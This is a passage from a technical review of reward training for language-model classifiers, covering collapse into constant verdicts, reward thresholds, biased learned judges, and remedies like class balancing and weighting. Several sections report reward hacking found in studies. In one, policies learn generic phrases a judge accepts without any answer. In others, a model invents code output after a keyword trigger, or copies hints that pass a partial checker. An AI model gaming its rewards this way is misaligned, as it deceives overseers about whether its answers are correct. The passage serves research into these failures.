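A coupling of 0 would mean that the model adjusts its verdicts on the two classes independently, and a coupling of 1 would mean that an update moves both classes equally. To measure coupling, the researchers computed the direction of the weight change that would make BUGGY more likely on each function, then compared the average directions for the two classes. The coupling was 0.89 and 0.99 for the two code models, and 1.03 and 0.98 for two models trained on a logic task. This means that before reward training, an update on one item moved the verdict on nearly all items in the same way.

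For the first code model κ is 0.92, so BUGGY initially has to earn almost twice as much reward as CORRECT to become more likely. Using the unweighted p, pr/b must exceed about 2.1. As the model's answers on the correct functions settle, W_o shrinks, κ falls toward 0 and the required ratio returns to 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately made the two classes equal. If there were three correct functions for each buggy one, and the model were equally unsure about each, the formula would give a κ of about 2.8, but no one has run that experiment. The formula also gives only the direction of a small step, and it replaces the coupling of each pair of items with an average, so it can't predict the exact timing of a run.

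### Where the threshold fell

The main experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a given statement follows from them. It can support DERIVABLE with a proof, and UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A checker can verify both, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, to imitate the uncheckable CORRECT. They used a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with proofs two or three levels deep. They also tested versions that they had first "sharpened" to raise p, by training them with a reward only for valid proofs and lists.

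The other tests used two code models and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could answer or decline grade-school maths problems. All runs used groups of eight and did not divide by the standard deviation. Each run was measured by recall on the class at risk (UNDERIVABLE or BUGGY) or, in maths, by the share of problems answered, taking the model's most probable answer. A run survived if this measure ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. For each side of the threshold, the table shows the closest ratio at which all runs had the same outcome.

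| Condition | Starting p | All collapsed at pr/b = | All survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

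As predicted, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, and the researchers fitted no constants to make that prediction. The evidence is strongest for Datalog. Three code runs with ratios above 1 ended between the two cutoffs, with BUGGY recall of 39%, 49% and 58%, so the threshold for code could be anywhere from 0.95 to 2. Most entries in the last two columns are based on one or two runs, the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and no run lasted more than 200 steps.

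### How a run below the threshold can recover

The success rate p can rise during training because a checker rewards only attempts that succeed. Below the threshold, each mixed group favours the sure answer on average, so attempts become rarer. The race in the paper's title is between these two changes, and if the remaining attempts improve fast enough, pr/b passes 1 before attempts stop.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control in which UNDERIVABLE earned r with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The expected reward at the start is the same as with the checker, but the model gains nothing by improving its lists.

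| Datalog base and pr/b | Final recall with checker | Final recall with lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| Depth 2, 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Depth 2, 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| Depth 3, 0.92 | 20–47% in three runs | 0% in three runs |
| Depth 2, 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Depth 2, 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine checked runs paired with them, five survived, two collapsed and two ended between the cutoffs. Both lottery runs above the threshold survived, so random reward alone doesn't cause a collapse.

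At a starting ratio of 0.95, the success rate of the checked runs rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which put the ratio at about 1.06. About 1 point of a 12-point rise in the success rate during training came from the model favoring easy problems, and the rest came from doing better on the same problems.

Near the threshold, the result of a single run depends partly on chance. The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps before one recovered and the other kept falling. The researchers built a simulation from their formula and fitted it only to runs at other ratios. For the depth-3 runs at 0.92, it predicted a 4–13% chance of survival for each checked run and collapse for every lottery run. The researchers recorded these predictions before the runs finished, and none of the six runs survived.

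### The early dip and the cost of paying too much

The extra term κ explains why recall can fall before it recovers in runs with a ratio above 1. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the depth-2 Datalog model's recall fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to 94–98%. The researchers estimate that κ had fallen far enough for the push to reverse after 11 to 18 steps, but recall in the training samples kept falling until steps 29 to 34. Part of the delay came from the optimizer, which follows a running average of past updates.

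The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder's BUGGY recall fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. At step 30, the collapse would have looked permanent. Recovery was possible because the model still occasionally sampled BUGGY.

When the researchers removed the correct functions from training, the dip disappeared, and BUGGY recall was 92% after 10 steps. However, training no longer rewarded the model for recognizing correct functions. By step 30 it had switched from one constant answer to the other and called every function buggy.

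A high r can have a similar effect when both classes are present, because the push toward BUGGY carries over to correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from the couplings measured before training that this carried-over push would outweigh the correct functions' own push above a ratio of about 2.2. The next table gives the final recalls, in percent, for runs on either side of that ratio, along with the balanced accuracy calculated from them.

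| pr/b | Qwen: BUGGY | Qwen: CORRECT | Qwen: balanced | Phi: BUGGY | Phi: CORRECT | Phi: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 73 | 65 | 74 | 69.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 3 | 100 | 51.5 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 68 | 49 | 94 | 71.5 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 76.5 | 66 | 78 | 72 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 69 | 87 | 52 | 69.5 |

At a ratio of 3, both models labeled only about half of the correct functions as correct. As the ratio rose from 1.25 to 3, Qwen2.5-Coder's BUGGY recall rose by 54 points, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 68% and 76.5%. Raising the ratio therefore mostly changed how readily the models answered BUGGY, and had a much smaller effect on how well they told the classes apart. Each result comes from a single run.

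Debugging models show a related bias toward changing code that is already correct. *PreciseCoder* (2026) measured how often models leave such code alone. After GRPO training with unit tests as the only reward, this rate fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and by smaller amounts for two larger ones. A different reward raised the smallest model's rate to 48.0% without any correct code in training, so a lack of correct examples doesn't always produce the bias.

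### Collapse into constant abstention

In the maths experiment, the break-even penalty under Chow's rule is λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. At four times this penalty, both of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs ended up declining at least 99% of the problems. These included every problem that the model had solved in all eight samples before training, so declining everything was not the best policy. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems. It needed to be right 75% of the time for answering to earn as much reward as declining, and its accuracy on the training problems passed that level within 40 steps.

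Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found both outcomes on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, their model declined every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while it kept declining more than 95% of the hard ones. They interpret this as the model learning where to abstain. The race could also explain this, if the model's answers improved just in time, but nobody has run the lottery control on these puzzles.

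Including hard questions in training can also make a model abstain on easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. On 500 new questions of the easier type, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

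A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median probability stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three pairs of runs, so the hard questions caused the silence on the easy ones. This is more direct evidence of coupling than a comparison of gradients, because it comes from changing the training and observing the result.

A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that when the model stops answering, the penalty's pull back toward the starting model shrinks by the same factor as the reward's push. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did eventually recover in a single run. It stopped answering by step 10, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, which is longer than most teams would have waited, and recovered before step 8,000.

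Standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation also moves the threshold. If only one rollout in a group of eight answers, its advantage is +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Once answers are rare, training therefore encourages them if more than half are right. With a penalty of 4.5, the team wants answers only above 82% confidence, but training would encourage them above 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold on their depth-2 Datalog model from a pr/b of 1 to about 0.77, though they didn't train with it.

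A small network trained on mazes gives a simpler case. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for failing and a fixed amount for walking to a safe square nearby. When the safe square earned 0.4, GRPO led the network to walk there every time within a few steps, although every maze had a solution. With a similar algorithm, the same thing happened at every safe reward of 0.3 or more, while a reward of 0.1 made the network abandon the safe square. Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradients that vanish as one outcome takes over, which explains why the network stayed at the safe square. It headed there in the first place because the safe reward was higher than the average reward for trying to reach the goal, which equals the network's success rate. They also found that training worked when the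 safe reward was below the current success rate.

A model can learn to answer "I don't know" to everything even when abstaining on answerable questions earns no reward. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models on algebra problems, half of which lacked the information needed for a solution. "Unknown" was correct only for that half. After GRPO training, all three models answered "Unknown" to every problem and scored exactly 50%. Before training, they had solved fewer than 1% of the solvable problems, so this case resembles the hard class in hallucination detection more than a case where abstaining earns a guaranteed reward.

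### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that always says DERIVABLE might have lost the ability to tell the two classes apart or might only have changed its answer. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and compares it with a cutoff. They fitted the probe to the depth-2 Datalog model before reward training, when it classified 99% of new problems correctly. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed from that starting point.

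They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a random derivable problem scores above a random underivable one. It is 0.5 for a probe with no information and 1 for perfect separation. Across the ten collapsed models it was 0.92 to 0.99, so the models' internal scores still separated the two classes well. However, the scores of underivable problems had risen so far that the probe, with its old cutoff, classified 55–98% of them as derivable.

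This matches what a large change in the shared bias would produce. It also means that a constant answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned. But the model in this experiment could already do the task before reward training, so the result doesn't apply to a model that collapses before learning to tell the classes apart. The researchers didn't probe the code models, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the probed information to answer.

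### Generous pay followed by a cut

If training raises p and stabilizes the model's answers on the other class, a reward low enough to cause collapse at the start should no longer do so. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a high r and lowering it once the model's success rate p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower r.

At depth 2, they trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to the level that gave the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The success rate had risen to 0.87 by then, so the ratio after the cut was 1.06. Recall stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps. In the four runs that used the lower reward from the start, recall had dropped to between 6% and 48% before recovering. After the cut, unsupported DERIVABLE answers returned in about 8% of training samples on underivable problems, then fell to about 2%.

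The schedule made more difference at depth 3, where the higher-reward phase was the 200 steps of sharpening. Three runs from the sharpened model stayed at 67% or higher at the lower reward and ended at 78–82%. Three runs without the higher-reward phase fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The runs with the schedule had more training in total. They also all started from the same sharpened model, so they don't show how much the results of the higher-reward phase vary.

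When the generous phase at depth 2 used the lottery, the success rate didn't rise. After the same cut, recall fell to 29% before recovering to 83%, so the check during the generous phase prevented the dip.

The schedule is untested on code, where it would be harder to use. Sharpening rewards only answers with a valid certificate, and CORRECT has none, so on code it would reward only BUGGY answers. A generous phase on code would also have to stay below a ratio of about 2.2 to avoid too many false alarms.

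### A code judge trained on skewed data

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming contests, using data in which 85% of the programs were faulty. The model can run its own tests before giving a verdict. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for matching the known verdict. Training reward rose while validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, and average tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. They conclude that the model was guessing the majority verdict. They don't report recall for each class, so it isn't clear how close the model came to giving a constant answer.

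In this run, rejection was the verdict that could be checked, but it was also the easy one because the model could reject a program without showing a bug. Under the old reward, always rejecting earned 0.85 per program and always accepting earned 0.15. The team's new reward gives 1.00 for correctly accepting a program. A correct rejection earns 0.05 without evidence, up to 0.20 with a legal test input, and 1.00 if the input breaks the program and the model names the right type of failure. Always rejecting with a legal input that breaks nothing now earns about 0.17, so neither constant answer has much of an advantage.

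With the new reward, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4%. Always rejecting would score 66.7%. The share of faulty programs that the model could break rose from 40.6% to 62.7% across this benchmark and a second one. The team didn't test the verdict-only model on the same benchmarks, so it's uncertain how much the new reward contributed to these gains.

They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the model accepted a faulty program. On the harder problems, precision for accepted programs rose from 78% to 81%, but recall fell from 77% to 63%, and they left this penalty out of the final model.

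## What changes when the reward comes from a learned model?

When a program compares each verdict with a known label, the reward for a constant answer depends only on the labels. But a judge model makes mistakes, and if it makes more of them on one class than on the other, its rewards can favour a constant answer even when the data are balanced.

### How a judge's errors tilt balanced data

Suppose half the solutions are correct and half are wrong, and a judge without access to the labels decides which verdicts earn a reward of 1. The table shows how often the judge gives that reward.

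| | Verdict True | Verdict False | Gain from the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |

The last column uses a formula from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at one rate and rejects right answers at another, the gain from being right falls from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the two rates. For the correct solutions, that is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The formula assumes the same two rates for every answer, so this example applies it to each class separately.

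In a classifier that ignores its input, wrong solutions push the shared bias toward False with a relative strength of 1, and correct solutions push it toward True with a strength of 0.6. An exact label check would produce the same ratio if 62.5% of the solutions were wrong. When half are wrong, always answering False earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, while always answering True earns 0.45. A model with 60% recall on both classes earns 0.63, so it would earn slightly more by always answering False. If the labels are also skewed, the two effects multiply. With 75% wrong solutions, the ratio of the push toward False to the push toward True would be 5 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 under an exact label check.

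The tilt depends on how much the judge's error rates differ between the classes, so a judge that makes more errors can produce no tilt. If this judge also rewarded 30% of wrong True verdicts and refused 10% of right False ones, it would make twice as many errors, but both gains would be 0.6 and the shared bias would not move. A pooled error rate therefore does not reveal the tilt. When the model answers at random, the judge in the table rejects 5% of right verdicts and accepts 15% of wrong ones, which looks acceptable.

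Dividing by the standard deviation makes this tilt worse as the model approaches the constant answer. The table gives the strength of each push in large groups, assuming the judge errs independently on each rollout.

| Probability of False | Toward False, from wrong solutions | Toward True, from correct solutions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
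| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 7.7 |

As the model settles on answering False, its rewards on wrong solutions become more uniform, so dividing by their spread amplifies the remaining signal. The division amplifies the signal much less on correct solutions, because the judge's random acceptances keep those rewards spread out.

The same randomness makes the collapse hard to see in one of the usual diagnostics, the share of groups with no reward spread. If all eight rollouts on a correct solution output False, the judge will still reward some and not others in 94% of such groups. The share would then level off near 53% instead of reaching 100%.

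If the judge's acceptance depends on how the model words its analysis, training on those mixed groups will also favour wording that gets a wrong False accepted. If the acceptance rate for wrong False answers rose from 30% to 90%, training would no longer push the model toward True, and always answering False would earn 0.95, the same as a perfect classifier.

None of this applies when a team checks the verdict against a known label and uses the judge only to grade the reasoning, as *AdvancedMathBench* describes, because a wrong verdict then gets no reward.

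### Replies that a judge accepts without an answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to answer open-ended questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge compared each reply with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During the run, replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved far from its starting point. It had begun to write generic phrases that contained no answer, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report that 94% of outputs had become one stock phrase.

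Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty replies to several judges on five sets of questions. On average, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 66.8% of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model accepted 80.6%, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 12.6%, so larger judges don't necessarily reject empty replies more often.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this failure, because the 72-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with human graders on normal replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge accepted 87.6% of empty replies to grade-school maths problems, but none when the researchers removed the question from its prompt and left the reply and the reference answer. This suggests that the question was part of the cause.

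Zhao and colleagues describe a single collapsed run, but Gupta and Joshi cite a later experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed. Most of the collapsed runs ended in empty outputs, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps.

These were all open-ended tasks. In a True-or-False classifier, a format check that requires a verdict would rule out the empty reply. Without that check, the model could learn to give an output that is neither True nor False. Even with it, the model could give the same verdict every time, along with whatever text the judge scores highly.

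### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* controls the reward errors more closely because it uses no learned judge. Models add and subtract decimal numbers, an exact checker scores their answers, and the researchers insert errors into the resulting rewards. This isn't a classification task either, because the answers are open-ended numbers.

The study sorts the outcomes into three types by true accuracy. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level of a clean run. In a plateau, it rises but stops well short of that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved on a single try.

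| Checker used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
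| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

"Delay" is generous for OLMo 3 in the fourth row, where it finished 13.5 points below the clean run.

The two keywords led to different outcomes because models used them in different ways. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it before their ordinary working, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and then made up its output. The researchers measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the rollouts that contain it, computed from the true reward. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start and tended to disappear if they were rare. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau.

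An untrained model usually gives both answers often, so a verdict is the most common trigger a classifier could have. Training will therefore almost certainly find an error tied to one verdict. In the running example, with 75% wrong solutions and even guessing, the verdict False has a conditional advantage of +0.5. If a judge accepted every False, accuracy would rise from 50% to 75% and stay there, which would be a plateau in this study's terms. If the model had started at 87.5% accuracy, the same constant answer would count as a collapse.

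Another test, similar to the tilted judge, changed the checker that accepts nearly right answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo 3. This is probably because one-sided errors push every answer in the same direction.

### Rising acceptance and falling correctness

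In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which an easy shortcut passes the checker almost every time. A 0.5-billion-parameter model replaces six digits according to a rule table and writes a twelve-digit result. The checker tests only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one error, so copying the hint earns the full reward.

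Before reward training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the checker would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five random seeds. On new prompts, the checker's average acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs.

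This task is also open-ended and has a fixed checker. Copying the hint is a constant strategy rather than a constant answer, because the output differs for each prompt. The model could have learned the real task, since correctness reached 95.2% when training also used the true labels of about a quarter of the accepted answers to discourage errors.

The starting mixture of correct and wrong accepted answers matters because each kind contributes to the update in proportion to how often the model produces it. In a simpler simulated task, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

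### When agreement earns the reward

Some methods use a majority vote instead of a judge or existing labels. The model answers each question many times, and every rollout that matches the most common answer earns the reward. Pan and colleagues call the resulting failure the consensus trap. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on maths questions, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer stayed near 70%.

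Rewards can be more accurate than the labels they are based on because wrong answers to a maths question vary. Suppose three of ten rollouts give the same wrong answer, six give other wrong answers, and one gives the right answer. The most common answer becomes the label, so the label is wrong, but the six rollouts with other wrong answers still correctly get zero reward. As training makes the answers more alike, the number of rollouts giving the most common wrong answer grows from three to nine or ten, and nearly every reward for that question becomes wrong.

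A two-answer classifier doesn't have this protection. If the majority verdict is wrong, every rollout that disagrees with it is right, so all the rewards for that input are wrong.

The base rates also stop affecting the result. Suppose a model ignores its input and answers False 60% of the time. In a large group, the majority verdict is False for every solution, so training pushes the model toward False as if the data contained only wrong solutions. If the model had started at 40%, training would have pushed it to always answer True. This happens even with balanced data, and the constant answer earns a reward of 1.

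Pan and colleagues' verifier that came to reject nearly every solution was a classifier trained on labels derived from votes. They suggest that it learned mostly from the features of wrong answers because wrong answers vary, while majority answers resemble one another. Their own method balances the two classes, and with it the verifier for the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept using both verdicts. Late in training, it rejected nearly half of the wrong majority answers and only about 5% of the right ones.

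In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards that need no human labels, again on open-ended maths. They trained three models on 7,500 problems and tracked accuracy on 5,000 others. Rewards for confident output raised accuracy at first and then led to collapse. With majority voting or a judge model, accuracy was noisier and levelled off too low. Under majority voting, the number of different answers per problem also soon dropped close to one.

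Their own method rewards the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can verify it. They also tested different ways to handle failed proof attempts. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks.

| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward if the proof fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Majority earns the reward anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
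| Plain majority voting | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up the collapse. But by their definitions, the last two rows use the same reward, since the majority answer earns it whether or not the proof succeeds. The 7-point gap between them for the largest model must come from chance or an undescribed difference in set-up. Rewarding unverified answers could therefore have lowered that model's score by anywhere from 2 to 9 points, and it had little or no effect on Llama's.

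False acceptances don't always lead to collapse. In this comparison, about 24% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, yet the models trained with it finished only 0.7 to 2.3 points below models trained with true labels.

### Why random errors do less harm

Random errors raise the expected reward of all wrong rollouts by one fixed amount and lower that of all right ones by another. Subtracting the group average removes the common part and leaves the true signal at reduced strength. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips.

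Reward errors don't average out across batches when they consistently favour outputs the model already produces frequently. Training reinforces those outputs, so they become more common and the errors have more influence on the next update. Majority voting is the clearest case, because the model's most common answer becomes the label. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

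The harm from an error also depends on whether the policy can increase it. When researchers used a model's own wrong answers as fixed reference labels, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% bad labels and by 9.8 points when all the labels were bad. The loss was much larger in the "python" runs, where the model could trigger the error in any reply.

Random errors can still do serious damage. Flipping half the rewards at random leaves no signal, and one Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on maths.

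For a classifier, the usual test of whether a judge's errors are random also needs to check whether the error rate depends on the verdict. The judge in the worked example errs at random within each combination of label and verdict, but its error rate differs between verdicts. The classifier chooses the verdict, so it can exploit this difference without learning any special wording.

### How high the reward curve can go

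If the reward comes from an exact label check, a constant answer can earn at most the base rate of the majority class. The next table shows the rewards from different sources in the running example, where 75% of the solutions are wrong.

| Source of reward | Always False | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label check | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Judge that accepts 30% of wrong False verdicts | 0.825 | 0.975 |
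| Judge that accepts 90% of wrong False verdicts | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Majority vote of the model's own rollouts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A team that looks for a plateau at 0.75 would miss the collapse in the last three rows. In the last two, the constant answer earns the same reward as perfect classification. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that if the only feedback on correctness comes from the verifier, no analysis of the training record can reveal whether the accepted answers are right.

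Counting the verdicts can still reveal a constant answer, because a team usually knows that both classes occur in its data. But it wouldn't reveal a classifier that varies its verdicts according to some cue that the reward model happens to score highly.

The type of reward can also change which answer training settles on. This depends on which answer the model favored at the start if the reward comes from a majority vote, and on which verdict the judge wrongly accepts more often if it comes from a judge. The judge's errors can shift as the model's writing improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If detection fell more for wrong True verdicts than for wrong False ones, a run drifting toward False could turn toward True without any change in the labels or fall in the reward.

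## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Yang and colleagues stopped their verifier's drift toward False by sampling equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Other teams have changed how much each class counts, asked the model for a probability instead of a verdict, or added terms that discourage certainty. Many of these changes mainly make the model more likely to give the rare answer. That helps when the model is missing rare cases, but it also produces more false alarms and doesn't necessarily make the model better at telling the classes apart.

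### Balancing the groups that carry a signal

Equal class counts in a batch don't guarantee that the classes have equal influence, because a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward has no effect on the update. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three tasks and measured the share of groups that contained both right and wrong verdicts. At the start of reward training, the share was only 18.8% for judging whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement (ContractNLI), 21.9% for judging from a paper's reviews whether a conference accepted it (ICLR Review), and 28.5% for judging from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital (MIMIC).

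Their method, Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO), fills each batch class by class. With two classes and a batch of 16, it works as follows:

1. Draw 48 candidates from each class, six times as many as the batch needs.
2. Sample eight rollouts for each candidate.
3. Discard every group whose rollouts all earned the same reward.
4. Keep the first eight remaining groups from each class. If a class has too few, fill the gap with random draws from that class.

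The order of class balancing and filtering matters. Suppose the solution verifier answers False 90% of the time on every solution, so that 57% of its groups contain both verdicts. If the team drew 96 solutions without regard to class, about 41 wrong ones and 14 correct ones would pass the filter, and a batch of 16 would still hold about 12 wrong solutions and 4 correct ones. Filtering would raise the number of useful groups per update from about 9 to 16 but leave the three-to-one ratio of wrong to correct solutions unchanged, so the verifier could drift toward False even faster.

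Balancing without filtering can still leave a batch with more useful groups from one class than from the other. If the model has settled on a verdict for most wrong solutions but only half of the correct ones, a batch with eight of each might have two useful groups from the wrong solutions and four from the correct ones. When Zhou and colleagues balanced without filtering, their model swung between over-predicting one class and another.

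The table gives macro F1 on the test sets.

| | ContractNLI | ICLR Review | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rarest class | 11% | 37% | 22% |
| Before reward training | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Without balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Without filtering | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |
| Supervised classifier, no reasoning | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

Balancing made a clear difference only on MIMIC. ContractNLI's rarest class is even rarer than MIMIC's, yet the model did slightly better on ContractNLI without balancing. This is likely because ContractNLI gives the model stronger evidence, which can overcome the skew. With BD-GRPO, balanced accuracy was 88% on ContractNLI and only 64% on MIMIC.

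Zhou and colleagues describe the MIMIC run without balancing as a collapse, because the model predicted a return to hospital for only 6% of patients when the true rate was 22%. Their published scores are detailed enough to work out roughly what each model did.

| | Without balancing | BD-GRPO | Always "no return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 6% | about 18% | 0% |
| Recall for returning patients | about 18% | about 40% | 0% |
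| False alarms among the others | about 3% | about 11% | 0% |
| Accuracy | about 80% | about 78% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | about 58% | 64% | 50% |

The run without balancing partially collapsed toward the constant answer, and it was slightly more accurate than either the constant answer or BD-GRPO. Because the reward was for accuracy, this shift was toward a higher reward. BD-GRPO found more than twice as many returning patients than that run did, but raised about four times as many false alarms.

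The two models may also separate the classes about equally well. If the evidence for each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread, these recalls and false-alarm rates imply that the class means are about one standard deviation apart in both models. By this estimate, balancing mostly made the model flag patients on less evidence. That makes it a good remedy if missing a patient does serious harm, but a team might get much the same result by changing a threshold if the model gives usable probabilities.

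BD-GRPO needs up to six times as many rollouts per update, but training took less time overall, at 1.6 to 3.9 hours on four H100 GPUs compared with 6.4 to 7.7 hours without filtering. This is partly because the version without filtering was set to run for three times as many updates, but BD-GRPO also reached its best score three to five times sooner. Each configuration ran with only one random seed.

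The method is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. When the model answers False 99% of the time, 48 candidates from a class yield only about four mixed groups. At 99.9%, they yield fewer than one, and the random draws that fill the gap carry almost no signal.

The supervised classifier in the last row of the macro F1 table tied with BD-GRPO on ICLR Review and came within 0.4 points of it on ContractNLI and 2.2 points on MIMIC. A team that needs only verdicts, without written reasoning, might avoid the problem by not using reward training.

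### Weighting by class frequency

Weighting keeps the original mix of data and makes each rare item count for more. The idea predates reward training for language-model classifiers. Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, scaled the reward by class frequency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) gives a version for any number of classes. For an item of class k, the reward is +λ for a right verdict and −λ for a wrong one, where λ is inversely proportional to the number of items in class k.

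In the running example, with 250 correct and 750 wrong solutions, a verdict on a correct solution then counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one. Suppose a right verdict earns 2 on a correct solution and 2/3 on a wrong one, and errors earn 0. If recall is s for True and t for False, the expected reward is

0.25 × 2s + 0.75 × (2/3)t = (s + t)/2

This is balanced accuracy, so always answering False no longer earns more than the 70% model. Switching to +λ and −λ changes only the reward's scale and zero point.

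Standard GRPO cancels these weights when it divides by the standard deviation, so a team has to either drop the division or apply the weights to the advantages afterwards, as Su and colleagues did in their hallucination study.

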